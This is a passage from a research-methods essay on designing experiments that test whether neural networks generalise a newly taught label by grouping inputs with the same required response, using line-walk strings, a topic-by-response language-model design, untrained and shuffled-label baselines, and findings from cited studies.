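Strings can also resemble each other move by move. Suppose the lesson includes RRSL, which ends at position 2. RRRSL ends at 3 and RRRRSL at 4, but the last four moves of both are RRSL. SSRS ends at 2 but differs from RRSL at every move. If RRRRSL gets the new label and SSRS does not, the network is probably relying on recent moves. A fair test would include both kinds of string and match their average overlap with the lesson at every position.

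Matching the last few moves isn't enough. Any two legal strings that contain the same moves in a different order end at the same position, so a network could succeed by recognising reordered versions of the taught strings. The test strings should therefore contain different numbers of each move from the taught ones. For example, RLRLRLRLR and RSRLSRSLS both have nine moves and end at 2, but the first has no stays and the second has four. String length should also vary, because nine-move strings that end at 2 or 4 always have an even number of stays and those that end at 3 have an odd number, which the network could use to tell the two groups apart.

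### How many examples a label takes

A network that groups positions 2, 3 and 4 should quickly learn a label that treats them alike, and should need more examples to learn one that separates them. The two labels must be equally difficult in other respects. One suitable pair is:

- A at 2, 3 and 4, and B at 1 and 5, which respects the group.
- A at 2 and 3, and B at 1, 4 and 5, which splits it.

Both labels change twice along the line, and both divide the five positions three to two.

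Suppose an idealised learner already has its groups and needs one labelled string from each, and each string is equally likely to end at any of the five positions. A learner that puts each position in its own group needs 11.4 strings on average, whichever label it is learning. A learner with the three next-move groups needs only 7.7 for the first label. It can never fully learn the second, because it must give positions 2, 3 and 4 the same answer and so can be right at no more than four of the five positions. A real network can split its groups with further training, and the number of extra examples it needs would measure how resistant the groups are to change.

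Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, used a similar count. They trained networks to judge whether two symbols were the same, tested them on new symbols, and varied how much the networks' internal representations changed during training. Their theory predicts that when the representations change a lot, about five training symbols are enough for nearly perfect accuracy. When the representations barely change, the number needed may grow with the square of the length of the symbols' codes. Simulations agreed with both predictions. Because the count depends on the training settings as well as the task, the comparison between the two labels on the line should use the same network and settings for both.

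### Crossing topic with response

In ordinary language, prompts that need the same response are often about the same topic. Researchers can separate response from topic by crossing them in a two-by-two design.

| | Required response: yes | Required response: no |
|---|---|---|
| **Rivers** | Does the Danube reach the Black Sea? | Does the Thames flow through Paris? |
| **Metals** | Is copper a metal? | Is glass a metal? |

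Suppose the lesson trains a language model to reply "violet" to other questions from the top-left cell, such as "Is the Nile longer than the Thames?" This lesson is compatible with two rules, "say violet instead of yes" and "say violet about rivers". Let $s$ be the share of test questions in a cell that get the new reply. The effects of response and topic are

$$E_{\text{response}} = \frac{s_{\text{river, yes}} + s_{\text{metal, yes}}}{2} - \frac{s_{\text{river, no}} + s_{\text{metal, no}}}{2}$$

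$$E_{\text{topic}} = \frac{s_{\text{river, yes}} + s_{\text{river, no}}}{2} - \frac{s_{\text{metal, yes}} + s_{\text{metal, no}}}{2}$$

Subtracting the second from the first leaves $s_{\text{metal, yes}} - s_{\text{river, no}}$, which compares the two cells that each share only one thing with the lesson, either the answer "yes" or the topic of rivers. The remaining cell, metal questions with the answer "no", shows whether the model has started saying "violet" to everything.

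Wording should be controlled as carefully as moves on the line. "Is copper a metal?" and "Is glass a metal?" differ by one word but need different answers, so they make a good matched pair. Each test prompt that needs the taught response should have a partner that needs a different response and shares just as many words with the lesson.

A model could pass the test in this example by changing only its last step, so that whatever used to produce "yes" now produces "violet". Any model that answered correctly beforehand could do this, so the triviality objection applies again. Researchers can avoid the problem by freezing the model, attaching a *fresh output layer* to the representations at some depth, and training only that layer on the lesson. If the label spreads to other inputs that call for the same response when the new layer reads from the middle of the model, the grouping was present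 before the final step. An intervention could then test whether the model uses the grouping.

*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) made a related comparison without teaching a model anything new. The researchers generated 1,600 puzzles in which a model infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to new grids. Each puzzle has a layout, such as a rectangle surrounded by dots, and an action, such as recolouring or moving objects. For each layer of the language model Qwen3.5-27B, they measured how often a puzzle's representation was closer to that of a puzzle with the same action than to that of one with a different action, where chance is 50%.

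Early layers grouped the puzzles mainly by layout. Grouping by action rose from 61.6% at the start to a peak of 73.4% at layer 39, where layout scored 62.5%. To check whether puzzles with the same action just looked alike, Mondorf and colleagues compared only puzzles with the same kind of layout and similar visual features, such as colours and grid size. The peak fell only to 71.6%, while the visual features alone scored about 60%.

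These results are evidence that the model's grouping shifts from the form of the input towards what the model has to do with it. However, two puzzles with the same action still require different output grids, so an action is a rule for producing responses rather than a response class. Mondorf and colleagues also caution that they have not shown the model relies on this grouping. Teaching the model a new label for one action in one layout, then testing it on the other three combinations, would turn their comparison into the two-by-two experiment.

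### Test items with nothing in common

Removing every shared feature is a stricter control than matching the amount of overlap. The line has only three symbols, so the network would need a second set of symbols from the start. It could read moves written either as L, S and R or as X, Y and Z, but always answer in L, S and R. Researchers would then teach the new label with one set and test it with the other.

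A network can fail a test of this kind for reasons unrelated to memorisation. Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper (2021), in *Invariance, encodings, and generalization*, considered a network that learns that AA and GG are good words and AG is a bad one, then has to judge YY and YZ. Let $D$ be the training words, none of which contains Y or Z, and let $\tau$ swap Y and Z in the second place of a word. The swap leaves the training words unchanged, so $\tau(D) = D$. If each letter has its own input unit, ordinary training also treats those units alike, so making the same swap in both the training words and the test word doesn't affect the rating $L$. Therefore

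$$L(D, \text{YZ}) = L(\tau(D), \tau(\text{YY})) = L(D, \text{YY})$$

With random starting weights, the two ratings have the same distribution across runs, though they may differ in any one run. The network therefore cannot reliably tell the words apart, however well it has learned the rule for familiar letters.

In experiments, networks with separate letter codes failed, as the proof predicts. When each letter's code had three active bits out of 26, the networks gave YY and ZZ higher average ratings than YZ and ZY. But with 24 letters in the training words, each active bit in the code for the new letter Y has about a 95% chance of also being active in the code for a familiar letter, so the partial success may reflect overlap between codes rather than an abstract idea of sameness.

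Success on inputs that share no features with the training examples can be just as misleading. In *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, Mitchell and Bowers (2021) trained networks to tell sequences like "ga ti ga" from sequences like "ga ti ti", then tested them on unfamiliar words. An ordinary network scored 45%, about chance, while a convolutional network, which applied the same weights to every word, scored 100%. In a second task, networks learned to copy five-digit binary numbers that all ended in 0, then were tested on numbers ending in 1. The ordinary network scored 12% and the convolutional network 100%.

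In the word task, the convolutional network's design forced it to give the same output to all sequences with the same pattern of repetition. It could not have memorised the training sequences separately, even if their labels had been random. Its success therefore shows what the design allows, but does not show that training favours classes over memorised cases. A fair comparison needs a network that could either learn the classes or memorise each sequence.

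Transformers have another problem with unfamiliar symbols. Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, found that the output weights for tokens that never appear in training become nearly identical. If $W_i$ and $W_j$ are the weights for two such tokens, one step of gradient descent gives

$$\|W_i' - W_j'\| \le \big(1 - \eta\lambda + \eta r^2 p\big)\,\|W_i - W_j\|$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $\lambda$ the strength of weight decay, $r$ the maximum length of a representation, and $p$ the highest probability that the network gives either token on the training data. As the network learns that these tokens never occur, $p$ approaches zero and the weights draw together. Many transformers use the same weights to read tokens as to produce them, so two new symbols may look almost the same to the network. It could then fail a problem such as "If U1 then U2" even if it had learned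 the logic.

Lazić and colleagues found the same collapse among 99 reserved tokens in Google's Gemma 3 models, so they would be a poor choice of new symbols. In small transformers, freezing or periodically resetting the token weights helped when combined with varied training symbols and a design that makes copying easier.

Guan and Bradic (2026) showed in *When Symbol Names Should Not Matter* that accidental repeats of a symbol across training items can push a new output layer, trained on frozen features, away from the general rule. In a same-or-different task with 20 symbols, two "same" pairs have a 5% chance of sharing a symbol, while two "different" pairs have a 19% chance. Even if two training sets use every symbol equally often and have the same number of repeats, they can differ in which items the repeats connect. Researchers should therefore match the classes on both the amount and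 the pattern of overlap.

### Baselines, repeats and sweeps

An *untrained network*, which learns the new label from random starting weights, shows how much a label spreads because of the network's design and the similarity of the inputs. In the line experiments of Vafa and colleagues, the five kinds of untrained network scored between 0.24 and 0.46 for giving the same label to strings that end at the same position. The untrained transformer scored more than half as high as the trained one.

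A *twin network trained on shuffled labels* is a stricter baseline. It has the same design and input strings as the original network, but each string's next-move target comes from another string picked at random. The training set must be small enough for the twin to memorise. The twin has then learned about the inputs and memorised responses to them, but its targets contain no information about which moves are legal at each position. If a new label spreads as far in the twin as in the original, the correct responses did not cause the spread.

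The test needs several random starts because a single network may give strings at 3 and 4 the label A by luck. If networks group strings by position, their labels for these strings should vary between starts, whereas grouping by next moves should produce A each time. Agreement between runs is therefore evidence of grouping by next moves, provided that half the runs swap A and B to cancel any general preference for one label.

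The amount of training on the new label can change the result. When Vafa and colleagues gave an Othello transformer 10 labelled examples, its agreement above chance was 0.86 for move lists that led to the same board and 0.64 for lists that led to different boards. With 500 examples, the figures were 0.58 and 0.15. A researcher who used only 10 examples would conclude that the network hardly distinguished boards. The length of training on the move-prediction task also matters, because the taxi network learned to group intersections by legal turns before it learned to tell the intersections apart.

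Network size and training settings need sweeps for similar reasons, and the best setting may lie between the extremes. In most of the tasks Tong and Pehlevan tried, networks whose representations changed more during training did better on new items. But when the task was to say whether two photographs showed the same kind of object, the networks whose representations changed most did worst, perhaps because they overfitted.

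*Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (2021) describes a test of whether a learner applies a general rule or compares new inputs with stored examples. Suppose a red square is a "dax", while a blue square and a blue circle are not. A learner that applies the colour rule would call a red circle a dax. A learner that compares examples would have no clear answer, because the red circle matches the red square in colour and the blue circle in shape.

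*Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* (2022) reports that transformers followed a rule when they had learned the examples in training, but compared examples when these were in the prompt. Training on sequences that required rules removed this difference. A new label might therefore extend to the rest of a class after fine-tuning but not after a prompt, or the reverse, so researchers should try both.

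### Results that would count against each view

It would be evidence against memorisation if a network whose design also allowed it to store cases extended a label to strings that shared no symbols with the lesson, and its shuffled twin did not. Memorisation would remain a possible explanation if the label reached only strings with the same recent moves, or if the twin did equally well.

The hypothesis that the network groups strings by their next moves would fail if a label taught at position 2 reliably carried over to new strings at position 2, the answers at positions 3 and 4 varied from run to run, and a label that splits {2, 3, 4} took no more examples to learn than one that keeps those positions together. The opposite pattern, in which the network gives label A at position 4 despite label B at position 5, would count against grouping by position alone. In the language-model version,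 if a new reply spread to river questions with the answer "no" but not to metal questions with the answer "yes", that would count against grouping by response at the depth where the new output layer was attached.

Some results would leave the question open. If the label did not spread at all, the network might have stored cases, the lesson might have been too short, or the new symbols might have had nearly identical weights. If it spread to every input, the network might have learned to give the same answer every time. A label that was strongest at 2, weaker at 3 and weakest at 4 would fit similarity, but also a network that keeps positions separate while placing those with the same legal moves closer together. The nine-position line could help distinguish these two explanations, because only similarity predicts a steady decline from 2 to 8.
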